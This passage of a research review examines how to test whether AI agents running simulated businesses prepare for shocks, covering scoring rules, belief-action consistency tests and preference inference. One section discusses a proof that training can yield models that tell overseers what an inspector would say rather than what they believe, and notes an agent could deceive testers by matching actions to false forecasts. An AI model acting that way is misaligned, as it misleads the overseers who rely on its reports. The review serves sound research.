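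We can learn almost nothing about reserves from the program's success. Each version had a simple reserve rule that stopped optional spending when cash fell to a set floor. The winning version's floor was $100,000, and raising it to $300,000 changed nothing, presumably because the company's balance never came close to either figure when it mattered.

In another test, run only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Chen and colleagues weakened the rival in stages and then removed it. A weaker rival generally left the company with more cash, and removing it made the task significantly easier, so the rival accounts for much of this world's difficulty. But any company would do better without a rival, whether or not it had prepared. A test of preparation would have to compare how much cash agents held before the first jump in the versions with and without a rival.

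The agents did think about bad outcomes. The notes of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 contain plans of the form "if this happens, do that", and both models used the word "if" more often than three weaker models. Counting a word is a crude measure, and writing a plan takes little effort. Chen and colleagues also had every agent submit a weekly cash forecast, so we can compare what an agent expected with what it did.

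### When a smaller reserve does better

Holding cash did not lower the lender's score, but in the online shops it left less money to buy goods to sell. Fan and colleagues found that large cash buffers protected shops from bankruptcy but limited their growth. Three models kept at least 15,000 yuan in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh of 18. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned the most had the smallest average buffers.

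These are average results over five runs for the five models with the highest final assets and the other three that went bankrupt:

| Model | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Largest fall, as a share of peak assets | Bankrupt runs (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 28% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 59% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 13% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 24% | 0 |
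| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 59% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130 | 69% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 98% | 4 |

A model that buys cheaply and sells quickly gets its money back sooner, so it can afford to keep a smaller cash buffer. Small buffers therefore don't necessarily cause high profits, and the same buffer might ruin a worse trader. To find the best size for a given model, a researcher would have to make it keep different minimum balances in otherwise identical runs.

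Most of the danger in this world was also predictable. Cash from sales never reached the wallet before day 15, and in 49 of the 90 runs the bank balance hit its lowest point in January. Two of GPT-5.5's shops spent their money before any sale could have paid out, and were bankrupt by day 17 without receiving any sales income. This resembles the shared-store experiment of Downes and colleagues, in which agents let a fixed, known cost exhaust their reserves. An agent that can't budget for a known delay is unlikely to budget for an unknown shock, but these are separate failures, and the first can happen in a year without any shocks.

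The year's calendar has ten market events, including natural disasters and supply failures, which change demand and can slow deliveries. A storm, for example, raises demand for food and lowers it for clothes. Agents learn of an event only when it begins. They learn of sales promotions a week ahead, but not the dates or the size of the discount. The exception is the first promotion of the year, which has already started when they hear of it. Suppliers retire after a hidden number of orders, so an agent that relies on one good supplier can lose it without warning. Goods in the warehouse would help an agent cope with a slow delivery or a retired supplier, and cash would help it switch to products that a storm had made popular.

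An agent may hold more goods than it currently needs because it chose to keep a reserve or because nobody wanted to buy them. One Qwen3.5-Plus agent filled four shops with goods in January, couldn't sell them and was bankrupt by May. In February, its stock would have looked like an impressive reserve. A stock count alone can't distinguish a reserve from a bad purchase, but sales figures, prices and the agent's notes can help.

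Shortages are just as easy to misread. In the supermarket, the hand-written policy ran short of at least one product on 122 of its 180 days, about two-thirds. GLM-5.1's store, which closed after 60 days, had shortages on only 14, less than a quarter. Guaranteeing that none of the 96 products ever ran out would cost far too much. Under the holding rule, the flour shop's best reserve is likewise 40 sacks, which still leaves it short in a fifth of shocks. Zhang and colleagues also found that 0.6 per cent of the hand-written policy's goods expired, compared with 6.6 per cent of Qwen3.5-397B's, so at least some of the weaker agents were holding too much of the wrong products.

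### One economy, a few runs

These tests differ in what threatens the business, but they have a similar weakness as evidence about preparation. Each puts all its agents through essentially one history:

| Business | Length | Runs behind each model's result | What repeats in every run | What the final figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender (Han and colleagues) | 132 months | Usually five | The economy's path | Revenue and cash, less the cost of enquiries |
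| Software company (Chen and colleagues) | 500 days | Three | The random seed | Cash |
| Online shops (Fan and colleagues) | 365 days | Five | The calendar and the demand model | Bank, wallet and escrow |
| Supermarket (Zhang and colleagues) | 180 days | The best one | The configuration | Cash, stock and goods on order |

In the online shops, two agents that take the same actions finish the year with the same amount of money, which makes it easier to compare models. But this also means that all 90 runs share a single draw of storms and supply failures. If the shocks that year happened to be mild, keeping small reserves would look wise, even after another 90 runs of the same year.

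The lender's fixed path has the opposite bias. The downturn comes in every run, so an agent that raises money early out of habit will always appear to have foreseen it. Language models may have this habit, since agents in the simulated Nepalese town held on to cash, and doing the same would have helped the lender. If the economy stayed favourable and holding cash had a cost, an agent with foresight might decide differently from one acting out of habit.

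With so few runs, most rankings are uncertain. Han and colleagues stress that Qwen3.5-9B beat Qwen3.5-397B, which is from the same family and over 40 times larger. The smaller model survived four of its five runs, and the larger one survived one. If both models were equally likely to survive, five survivors in ten runs would still be split at least this unevenly about one time in five. The result is good reason to doubt that size is enough for this task, but weak evidence that the smaller model is better at it.

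The distribution of bankruptcies among models at the software company is even closer to what chance would produce. If every model had the same 52 per cent risk per run, about two of the 16 would be expected to survive all three runs and about two to fail all three. In fact, three survived all three and four failed all three. How long the companies lasted and how much they earned separate the models better. Grok 4.20's companies lasted only 36 days on average, while Claude Fable 5 made $12.6 million in one run. But a model's best result from three runs is weak evidence that it builds reserves, because reserves matter when a run goes badly.

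The software around the model also affects the results. Chen and colleagues used a minimal program that clears the agent's history each week and keeps a file of its notes. When they ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two popular coding tools, both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than with the minimal program. A low reserve might therefore result from a tool that encourages the model to finish quickly.

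Failures by models from early 2026 may not persist in their successors. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, average final assets in the online shops doubled and bankruptcies fell from two in five runs to none. The newest models in the lender's results are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newest in the supermarket's are GPT-5.5 and models of about the same age. The results for the software company and the online shops include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but none of the four sets covers the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 models that Ezaki and colleagues used in their server experiment.

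### Paying agents to save

An agent that runs a simulated shop and is scored on its final cash has a reason to save even if nothing ever goes wrong, because saving is part of its goal. Such worlds are therefore poor tests of the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about resources that an agent wants as a means to something else.

In its best run at the software company, Claude Fable 5 held far more cash than its own forecast could justify as a reserve, but every dollar raised its score. On day 469, with about $12.6 million in cash, it wrote a program to forecast the final weeks under several assumptions. In the worst case, which it labelled a storm, only 40 per cent of the customers due to pay that week would do so, and the company would lose about $129,000 over the week. Its cash was almost a hundred times that loss.

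The two motives are easier to distinguish early in a run. Cash spent on growth in the first months can bring in much more by the end, so an agent interested only in its final balance should invest nearly all of it unless it fears a shortage. The thin buffers of the best online shops are therefore informative despite the score. The lender's are less so, because selling shares never forced it to choose between saving and growth.

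A designer could also reward something other than the reserve. The online shops nearly do this with goods, because unsold stock counts for nothing at the end of the year. An agent that keeps spare goods in June pays to store them and gains only if it sells them later. The supermarket's final net worth includes stock and even undelivered orders, so an agent could fill the storeroom on the last day without lowering its result much. In the flour shop, the designer could score the number of households fed and ignore any remaining cash and flour. A shopkeeper that still built a reserve under that rule, and used it up before the final day, would be saving for a reason other than the score.

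## Asking agents what they expect

An agent running a shop may store extra flour because it expects the bridge to collapse, or it may do so whatever it expects. The simplest way to find out is to ask the agent how likely a collapse is. But its estimate may be wrong, and even an accurate estimate may not affect how it runs the shop.

### Scoring a probability

One day's outcome can't show whether it was right to give the bridge a 5 per cent chance of falling, so researchers average the scores of many forecasts. Glenn Brier proposed the most common score in 1950, for weather forecasts. If $f$ is the stated probability of a shock, and $y$ is 1 when a shock comes and 0 when it doesn't, the *Brier score* is $(f - y)^2$, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.05 scores 0.0025 on a day without a shock and 0.9025 on a day when the bridge falls.

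If the true probability is $p$, the average score has two parts, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, set out:

$$E\left[(f - y)^2\right] = (p - f)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The forecaster's error adds $(p - f)^2$ to the average penalty, and chance adds $p(1 - p)$, which a better forecast cannot reduce. The average is lowest when $f = p$, so a forecaster that wants the best score should state the probability it believes. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper, such as one that uses the distance between $f$ and $y$ as the penalty. Under that rule, at a hazard of 0.05, an accurate forecast has an average penalty of 0.095 and a forecast of zero has only 0.05, so the forecaster would score best by reporting no risk.

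These are the results of giving the same forecast every day when the true hazard is 0.05, with the costs used for the holding rule:

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Stock that fits the forecast (sacks) | Average gain per period from that stock (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.0484 | 25 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 0.0500 | 45 | 79 |

Forecasts of 0 and 0.10 get the same Brier score, but a shop gives up 80 coins a period by acting on the first and about one by acting on the second. A good Brier score for rare shocks is therefore a poor guide to whether the forecasts are good enough to run a shop on.

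The scores are also hard to tell apart. On a quiet day, a forecast of 0.02 beats a forecast of 0.05 by 0.0021, and on the day of a collapse it loses by 0.0579. The average difference is 0.0009, with a standard deviation of about 0.0131 a day. For the average to reach twice its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, a researcher needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.0131}{0.0009}\right)^2 \approx 845$$

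independent days (using unrounded figures), or more than nine ninety-day runs. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, charges a forecaster $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to what happened. It would separate the two forecasts in about 640 days, but a single collapse after a forecast of zero produces an infinite penalty.

In a simulated town, the designer knows the hazard $p$ and can calculate a forecast's error, $(p - f)^2$, without waiting for a collapse. If the agent cannot know the hazard, the designer should compare its forecast with the best one it could have made from what it has seen. For example, suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05, and late deliveries are more common when it is 0.05. An agent that knows these odds should forecast 0.03 on the first morning, even in a town where the hazard is 0.01, and about 0.048 after twenty days with four late deliveries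 and no collapse.

### Forecasts that are too good

Scoring forecasts against outcomes is still useful for finding leaks. If the hazard is always 0.05 and the draw is secret, no forecaster can average less than 0.0475 in the long run. An agent that has found the schedule can score zero, and one that has found a warning sign will score somewhere in between. For example, suppose the river rises on one day in ten, and the bridge falls half the time when the river is high and never otherwise. An agent that has noticed this can forecast 0.5 when the river is high and zero on other days, and will average 0.025.

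A lucky run can make it look as if information about the shocks has leaked to the agent. If no bridge falls for ninety days, even a constant forecast of 0.05 scores 0.0025. The researcher should therefore compare the agent's score with that of the constant forecast on the same days. The advantage of the agent that watches the river would then reach two standard errors after about 190 days.

The baseline also has to include everything the agent could properly have learned. Where shocks cluster, an agent that raises its forecast after a shock should beat a constant forecast even if nothing has leaked. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the schedule stayed secret. An agent that knew the date could keep forecasting 0.05, and the leak would show only in its stock on the evening before the shock.

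### Forecasts from a business and from the news

In the software company simulation, Chen and colleagues asked every agent each week how much cash it would have four weeks later. They compared five of the models by their average percentage error over the first four weeks, when most of the companies were still in business. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, whose companies also failed sooner. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the stronger models better understood how the world worked and how long their decisions took to have an effect.

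That is plausible, but it reveals little about whether the agents expected shocks. The simulator keeps the rival inactive until a set day and makes its early moves less frequent, so the first forecasts were mostly about bills and customers. Each forecast was also a single sum of money, so an agent could not report, for example, a one-in-ten chance of bankruptcy. And the agent partly controls its own cash, so it can make a forecast come true by spending less. Asking the agent how likely the rival is to make a particular move next would better measure what it expects from the world.

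In FutureSim, the replay of news from early 2026, agents did give probabilities, and they couldn't influence the events. Goel and colleagues let them name up to five possible answers to each question and divide their probability among them. An agent could revise its forecast on any simulated day until the answer came out. The score for each question was

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \sum_o \left(p_o - \mathbf{1}[o = \text{truth}]\right)^2$$

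where $p_o$ is the probability given to answer $o$, and the bracket is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the true answer even if the agent didn't name it. Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, full confidence in a wrong one scores −1, and making no forecast scores 0. An agent that gives 0.1 to the right answer and 0.6 to a wrong one gets −0.17, so it would have done better to stay silent.

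GPT-5.5 was the only model with a positive score on the first day. The open-weight models, running in the software their developers recommended, stayed below zero throughout the three months, even as their accuracy improved. Their scores rose above zero when Goel and colleagues gave them better tools for notes and some guidance on forecasting. A model can thus learn which outcome is most likely and still assign it a bad probability, which matters because the size of a reserve depends on that probability. Simple accuracy would be useless for judging forecasts of rare shocks, because a shopkeeper agent that predicts "no collapse" every morning is right 95 per cent of the time.

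Even GPT-5.5 seems to have been overconfident. It gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 27.4 per cent of its wrong final answers, and at least 0.75 to 9.1 per cent. Some such errors are normal, since a forecast of 50 per cent should be wrong half the time. But GPT-5.5 was right on only a quarter of the questions, so even if it had given every correct answer a probability of at least 0.5, only about 55 per cent of its answers at that level would have been right.

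Goel and colleagues also saw models treat reasons they had written in their notes as settled facts, and then make overconfident mistakes. A shopkeeper that once wrote "the bridge is sound" could do the same. In early trials, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on the first day and then just advanced the calendar, until the researchers added instructions to keep updating them. An old forecast may only show that the agent hasn't thought about the question lately, so a researcher should ask every agent on the same mornings.

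### Whether the answers fit the decisions

An agent can make a good forecast and then not act on it. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, using the Trust Game. One player gets $10 and decides how much to send to another, who receives triple that amount and chooses how much to return. The researchers asked three older models how traits such as age or openness affect the amount people send. Then they had the same models play the game as 50 invented people.

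When the models knew the rules and predicted dollar amounts, the typical correlation between the predicted ranking and the ranking in play was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was asked. When asked about trust in general, Llama 3.1 70B ranked age groups in the exact reverse of the order seen in its play, but when asked about dollars, its ranking matched perfectly. In games with several rounds, the models' forecasts of their own moves tended to be less accurate for rounds further ahead. A researcher studying the flour shop should therefore ask the agent about bridges and deliveries rather than whether it is cautious.

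In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two stricter tests using medical diagnosis. A model reads a patient's details and states the probability $p$ that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate conversation, the model reads the same details and chooses an action $a$: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. The researchers know the true answer $\theta$, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise.

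If the stated probability sums up everything the model knows about the patient, the action should carry no further information about the truth:

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

Among patients to whom the model gave a 30 per cent chance of having the condition, those it diagnosed should be no more likely to have it than those it cleared. If they are more likely to have it, the model's decisions use information that its stated probability doesn't reflect.

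The other test is whether choices shift consistently as the stated probability rises. Let $q_a(p)$ be how often the model chooses action $a$ when it states $p$, and let $d_a$ be how much more that action is worth when the condition is present than when it is absent. For any two stated probabilities $p < p'$, the model should satisfy

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

The model's values $d_a$ are unknown, so a program searches for any set of values that would make its choices consistent. The model fails only if no such set exists. Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into five groups from low to high and measure the smallest rise from one group to the next, using the values most favourable to the model. A negative number means the choices moved the wrong way between at least one pair of neighbouring groups.

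An agent that picked both its probabilities and its actions at random would pass the independence test, so both tests are needed. Yamin and colleagues proved that the answers and actions of an agent that passes both can't be distinguished from those of a nearly rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs. "Nearly rational" allows for some randomness in its choices. An agent can pass with inaccurate beliefs, such as that every disease is twice as common as it really is, provided it acts on them.

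The experiments covered heart disease, diabetes, and children with fever or persistent crying, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. To measure how much the stated probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the condition from the stated probability and another to predict it from the probability and the action together. These are the averages over the four medical settings:

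| Model | Reduction in prediction error from knowing the action | Smallest rise between groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed a direct statistical test of independence. Yamin and colleagues consider the failures small for the strongest models. That is fair for the averages, but in the heart disease cases, knowing the action reduced the error by 9.9 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. For fever, the average reduction across all models was only 2.1 per cent. A model that states its beliefs fairly fully on one subject may not do so on another.

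The models did better at shifting their choices consistently. The smallest rise was clearly above zero in nine combinations and compatible with zero in six. Only Llama's choices in the fever cases clearly moved the wrong way. In the crying cases, Llama had the largest rise of any combination, 0.266, but its actions also carried the most unstated information, so an agent's choices can respond strongly to its stated belief and still reflect much information that the belief leaves out.

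Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities agreed with one another. In the flour town, this would mean asking the agent how likely the town is to be risky, how likely a collapse is if it is risky, and how likely a collapse is if it is safe. If the answers are 50, 5 and 1 per cent, the agent should put the overall chance of a collapse at 3 per cent. The models were typically much less consistent than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this check, so a shopkeeper whose probabilities are inconsistent may still be acting on the probability it gives for tomorrow.

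### Testing a reserve against a forecast

For the flour shop, the action is the number of sacks in the back room and the outcome is whether the bridge falls. The researcher collects many mornings on which the agent stated the same probability of a collapse, and checks whether the bridge fell more often when the agent held more sacks. Suppose an agent always puts the probability at 3 per cent, but holds 10 sacks after one late delivery and 39 after four. With the odds used earlier, the bridge falls on about 1.2 per cent of days with 10 sacks and 4.8 per cent of days with 39. The agent has learned from the late deliveries, although its forecasts don't show it. About 190 independent mornings of each kind would be enough to detect the difference.

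Every agent passes the test in a town with one constant hazard and no leaks, because nothing there, including the agent's stock, can predict a collapse. To make the test informative, the designer needs towns with different hazards, or warning signs within a town. It also helps to ask agents how likely the town is to be risky, because the designer knows the answer in every run, whereas most days have no collapse to learn from.

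For the consistency test, the researcher can sort stocks into bands, such as none, 1 to 20 sacks, 21 to 40, and more. Higher forecasts should go with higher bands. If the agent holds 40 sacks whether its forecast is 1 per cent or 10, it is probably stocking out of habit. The researcher should compare mornings with the same cash, prices, storage costs and days remaining, because Yamin and colleagues' method assumes that what the agent wants doesn't vary with what it sees. A shopkeeper that expects a collapse may still hold little flour because it is short of cash or because the run ends tomorrow.

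### When the question gives the answer away

Asking an agent "How likely is the bridge to collapse?" hints at a collapse as much as a warning on the morning screen would. In experiments with people, stating a belief can also change what a person does next. With language models, a researcher can avoid both problems by asking a separate copy of the agent. Yamin and colleagues collected beliefs and decisions in separate conversations for this reason. In the flour town, the program would save the agent's full record and notes each morning, ask a copy the question, and discard the copy. The original would continue without having seen the question.

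This protects the agent's behaviour, but the question can still affect the copy's answer. The original may never have thought about the bridge, and the copy may give it a 10 per cent chance of falling only because someone asked. One remedy is to ask about many events at once, including some that can't happen in this town. Another is to ask what might change over the next month and let the agent name the events, much as the FutureSim agents had to produce their own answers. If the copies rarely mention the bridge until asked about it, their answers to a direct question are weak evidence of what the original expects.

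A researcher who has to question the agent during its run can at least measure how the question affects its behavior by leaving it out of some runs and comparing the stocks. The weekly forecasts at the software company were part of the run and may have made the agents plan more carefully.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can change what it predicts if the shop's owner sees it. Suppose the bridge is sure to close next week, and the owner fills the back room with stock if the forecast chance of running short is above 50 per cent. Any forecast above 50 per cent then prevents the shortage and any other forecast lets it happen, so no forecast can be right. Boeken and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasts of Covid-19 cases, which can lead governments to take measures that keep cases down.

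Their solution is a *conditional forecast*, which gives one probability for each thing the owner might do. "Certain if the room is empty, impossible if it is full" is correct whatever the owner decides. This works if the forecast affects shortages only through the stock, and if nothing else influences both the stock and shortages. If the bakers also read the forecast and start hoarding, the conditional forecast can fail too. Questions about the bridge itself don't have this problem, because a forecast can't make the bridge fall.

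Conditional forecasts are harder to score, however, because the owner does only one of the things they cover. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that also works for two flour suppliers. One delivers on time with a probability of 0.5 and the other with a probability of 0.25, and the shop uses whichever has the better forecast:

| Forecasts for the two suppliers | Supplier the shop uses | Average Brier score |
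|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | The better one | 0.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 (false about the better one) | The worse one | 0.19 |

The forecaster gets a better score by lying, because the worse supplier is easier to predict and nobody checks the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues proved the general result that ordinary scoring rules cannot make correct conditional forecasts the best strategy unless there are limits on how forecasts influence decisions.

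They offer two ways out. The first is to pay the forecaster mainly for how well the shop does:

$$\text{score} = U + \Delta\,(1 - \text{Brier score})$$

$U$ is the shop's result on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\Delta$ must be smaller than the difference in average result between any two choices. Here, on-time deliveries differ by 0.25, so $\Delta$ could be 0.2. Honest forecasts then earn 0.65 on average and the false ones 0.41. The designer has to know roughly how much the choices differ in average result, and the forecaster has to know that the shop will follow its advice.

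The other solution removes the part of the Brier score that comes from chance. The researcher repeats the situation $n$ times, finds the share $\hat p$ of deliveries that came on time, and uses

$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}{n - 1}$$

On average this equals $(p - f)^2$, so an easy-to-predict supplier no longer brings an advantage. The forecaster can still lie without penalty about the supplier the shop never uses. In a simulated town, the researcher can fix that by running the same morning with each supplier and scoring both forecasts.

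This is unnecessary when a discarded copy makes the forecast, because its answer doesn't affect the shop, but it matters when agents use their own forecasts to plan. If the software company's score had depended on the accuracy of the weekly cash forecasts, an agent could have raised the score by stopping all investment and letting its cash run down at a predictable rate.

### Whether any reward can guarantee honesty

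Under a proper scoring rule, an agent trying to maximize its expected score does best by reporting its probabilities honestly. A language model may not be trying to maximize its score, and telling it about the score does not reward it for a good one. When Yamin and colleagues told their models that their answers would be scored by squared error, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed their probabilities no more than they did when simply asked again. Llama changed its answers considerably more.

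Developers could instead train a model on the score and hope that it stays honest when nobody can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training cannot guarantee this. Suppose a model is rewarded when its answer to "Is the bridge sound?" matches an inspector's. The inspector is always right in dry weather but misses flood damage. If all the training takes place in dry weather, a model that says what it believes and a model that says what the inspector would write both get perfect marks. Their answers differ after a flood, but the training did not favour the honest model.

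The result is worse if the inspector makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict. A model that predicts the inspector's judgments then gets more reward than an honest one, so every fully capable model that training produces is dishonest.

The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The training has no preference between models that do equally well on the training questions, and it judges them only by their behaviour.
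- The model is capable enough to choose the best answer under any change of conditions.
- The model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and the model makes no mistakes about what it directly observes.
- An honest answer is the single value that the model thinks most likely.

The result about learnable mistakes also assumes that the model's answers affect only its reward, so it would not apply to forecasts that the shop acts on.

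The theorem depends heavily on the requirement that training favour neither honest nor dishonest models. Real training may favour one or the other for reasons the theorem doesn't cover, so the theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is. Developers who can inspect a model's internals also have more evidence than its behaviour alone, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such inspection to guide training.

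Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty also fits rare shocks badly. Under it, a model that puts the risk of the bridge failing on a given day at 1 per cent and one that puts it at 40 can both honestly answer "It will hold", because that is the most likely outcome. They chose to study plain statements rather than probabilities, and they distinguish their problem from the one that scoring rules solve. A scoring rule works on an agent that has fixed goals and gets a reward for the particular answer. They ask whether training produces a model that is still honest when there is no reward.

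In the flour town, the designer knows whether the bridge fell without relying on an inspector. The risk comes when the same model advises a real warehouse. A model that said there was no danger while storing flour for a collapse could fail Yamin and colleagues' independence test, because its stock would predict collapses that its forecasts ruled out. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deceive them and still pass. To do so, it would have to match its stock to its false forecasts. For example, a shopkeeper that believed the hazard was 0.05 but claimed it was 0.01 would have to keep the back room empty and give up 80 coins a period.

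## Inferring expectations from choices and internal states

A shopkeeper loses nothing by misstating its forecast, but it loses coins every period that it holds the wrong amount of flour. Its choices are therefore useful evidence of what it expects, even if nobody asks. If the agent is artificial, a researcher can also examine the numbers inside its network. To infer a probability from either kind of evidence, the researcher must make some assumptions about what the agent wants.

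### Running the holding rule backwards

The holding rule gives the best stock for a known hazard. A researcher who knows the stock can run it in the other direction. If a shock is equally likely to require any amount from 0 to 50 sacks, a stock of $s$ implies

$$hb = \frac{c}{1 - s/50}$$

With a carrying cost of 1 coin, a stock of 25 sacks implies that $hb$ is 2. An agent would hold this stock if it expected a hazard of 0.02 and a loss of 100 coins per missing sack, but also if it expected a hazard of 0.04 and a loss of 50 coins per missing sack.

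The designer set the penalty at 100 coins, but $b$ is still uncertain because the agent's stock depends on what it thinks is at stake. It may have misread the contract, or it may care about the bakers as well as the penalty. Changing the penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one agent believes the hazard is 0.02 and counts penalties in full, while another believes it is 0.04 and counts them at half their value. Both raise their stock to about 38 sacks if the designer doubles the penalty, and both hold nothing if the designer halves it.

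The inferred value of $hb$ also depends on the agent's beliefs about the size of shocks. If the agent thinks the bakers could need up to 100 sacks, a stock of 25 implies that $hb$ is only 1.33. The inference is also very imprecise when the back room is nearly full, because going from 48 sacks to 49 doubles the implied value from 25 to 50.

### Selling the agent a claim

To separate the hazard from the stakes, the researcher can offer the agent a *contingent claim*, a contract that pays only if a particular event happens. Suppose the contract pays 100 coins if a shock comes next period and nothing otherwise. On average it pays $100h$ coins, so a risk-neutral agent that values it at 2 coins expects a hazard of 0.02. This value doesn't depend on the bakers' penalty. If the same agent holds 25 sacks, it must think each missing sack would cost it 100 coins. If it holds 25 sacks but values the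 claim at 4 coins, it must think the cost is 50 coins.

To give the agent a reason to reveal what the claim is worth to it, the researcher can ask for the highest price it would pay, draw a price at random, and sell it the claim at the drawn price if that is no higher than the price it named. The agent may buy at a loss if it names too high a price, or miss a bargain if it names too low a price. As with a direct question, it is best to make the offer to a copy of the agent and include claims on many other events.

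Risk aversion distorts the price an agent will pay for a claim that pays out if a shock comes. Suppose the agent believes the hazard is 0.02, and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, which will be 1,000 coins if next period is quiet and 500 if a shock comes. It will pay up to 3.6 coins for a claim that pays 100 coins after a shock, because it values extra coins more when it is poorer. A researcher who assumed it was risk-neutral would infer a hazard of 0.036.

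The error can also go the other way. If the agent could sell its flour at shortage prices and would have 2,000 coins after a shock, it would pay only about 1 coin for the claim, and the inferred hazard would be 0.01. For small claims, the relationship is

$$\frac{q}{1 - q} = m \times \frac{h}{1 - h}$$

where $q$ is the price per coin of payout, and $m$ is the worth of an extra coin after a shock divided by its worth in a quiet period. The price therefore combines the agent's belief with how much it needs the money, much as the stock combines the hazard with the penalty.

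One solution is to make the agent's wealth independent of the bridge. The researcher could tell the copy that its shop has been sold for 1,000 coins and then offer the claim. The copy has seen the same evidence about the bridge but no longer loses anything if the bridge falls, so $m$ is close to 1. With the same logarithmic utility, it would pay about 1.9 coins for the claim. This works only if the copy believes that the shop has been sold.

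The researcher can also vary the prize. A rational agent should act on the same probability whatever it stands to win, a property that Yamin and colleagues call *prize independence*. For example, the copy might value one claim that pays in coins and another that gives a lottery ticket. If the two valuations imply very different hazards, either the agent values the prizes differently after a shock or no single probability explains its choices.

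### Beliefs and preferences

These methods all assume that the agent is pursuing something sensible in a fairly sensible way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe an agent by two parts: a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's skills and biases, and its false beliefs as well. The observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi$ and has to find a pair for which

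$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. A shopkeeper that holds 40 sacks may be guarding against a bridge collapse, but these explanations fit its behaviour just as well:

- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule for ordering flour.
- It is rewarded for exactly the actions it takes, and it always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
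- It is penalised for exactly the actions it takes, and it always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out these absurd-sounding ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the absurd ones contain little else. A sensible account of the agent's goals and mistakes is likely to be longer. Reversing both the goals and the planner in the sensible account gives another explanation that is about as simple, but in which the agent wants the exact opposite.

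The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and acknowledge that defining one is an open problem.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because their proof assumes that the observer can already predict everything it will do. The observer has to add what they call *normative assumptions*, which cannot come from observation alone. For the flour town, it may be enough to assume that the agent prefers more coins to fewer and that its tastes don't depend on the hazard. Yamin and colleagues note that without such an assumption about tastes, any choice could be rational. An agent that stores flour when the river is high might just like having flour on those mornings.

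A designer has better grounds for such assumptions than someone watching people in ordinary life, because the designer can make two towns identical except for the hazard and may know what reward the agent was trained on. But the trained agent may pursue a different goal, like the grid-world agent that kept collecting materials instead of finishing its bow.

### The same agent at five hazards

Matched worlds, which share every random draw, make it possible to compare an agent's stock at different hazards. These are the results with the usual costs, including those for an agent that always holds 40 sacks:

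| Hazard per period | Best stock (sacks) | Average gain from the best stock (coins) | Average gain from always holding 40 (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −16 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 202.5 | 200 |

An agent that holds 40 sacks in all five towns is not responding to risk. If a researcher tested it only at a hazard of 0.05, it would look like a perfect forecaster. Its profits look good in the three riskiest towns, where its habit costs it at most 4.5 coins a period. The habit is expensive only in the two safest towns, so those towns are the best places to detect it.

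The agent needs time to learn the hazard before the researcher makes this comparison. While it has little evidence, its best stock may be well above zero even in a town where the bridge never falls.

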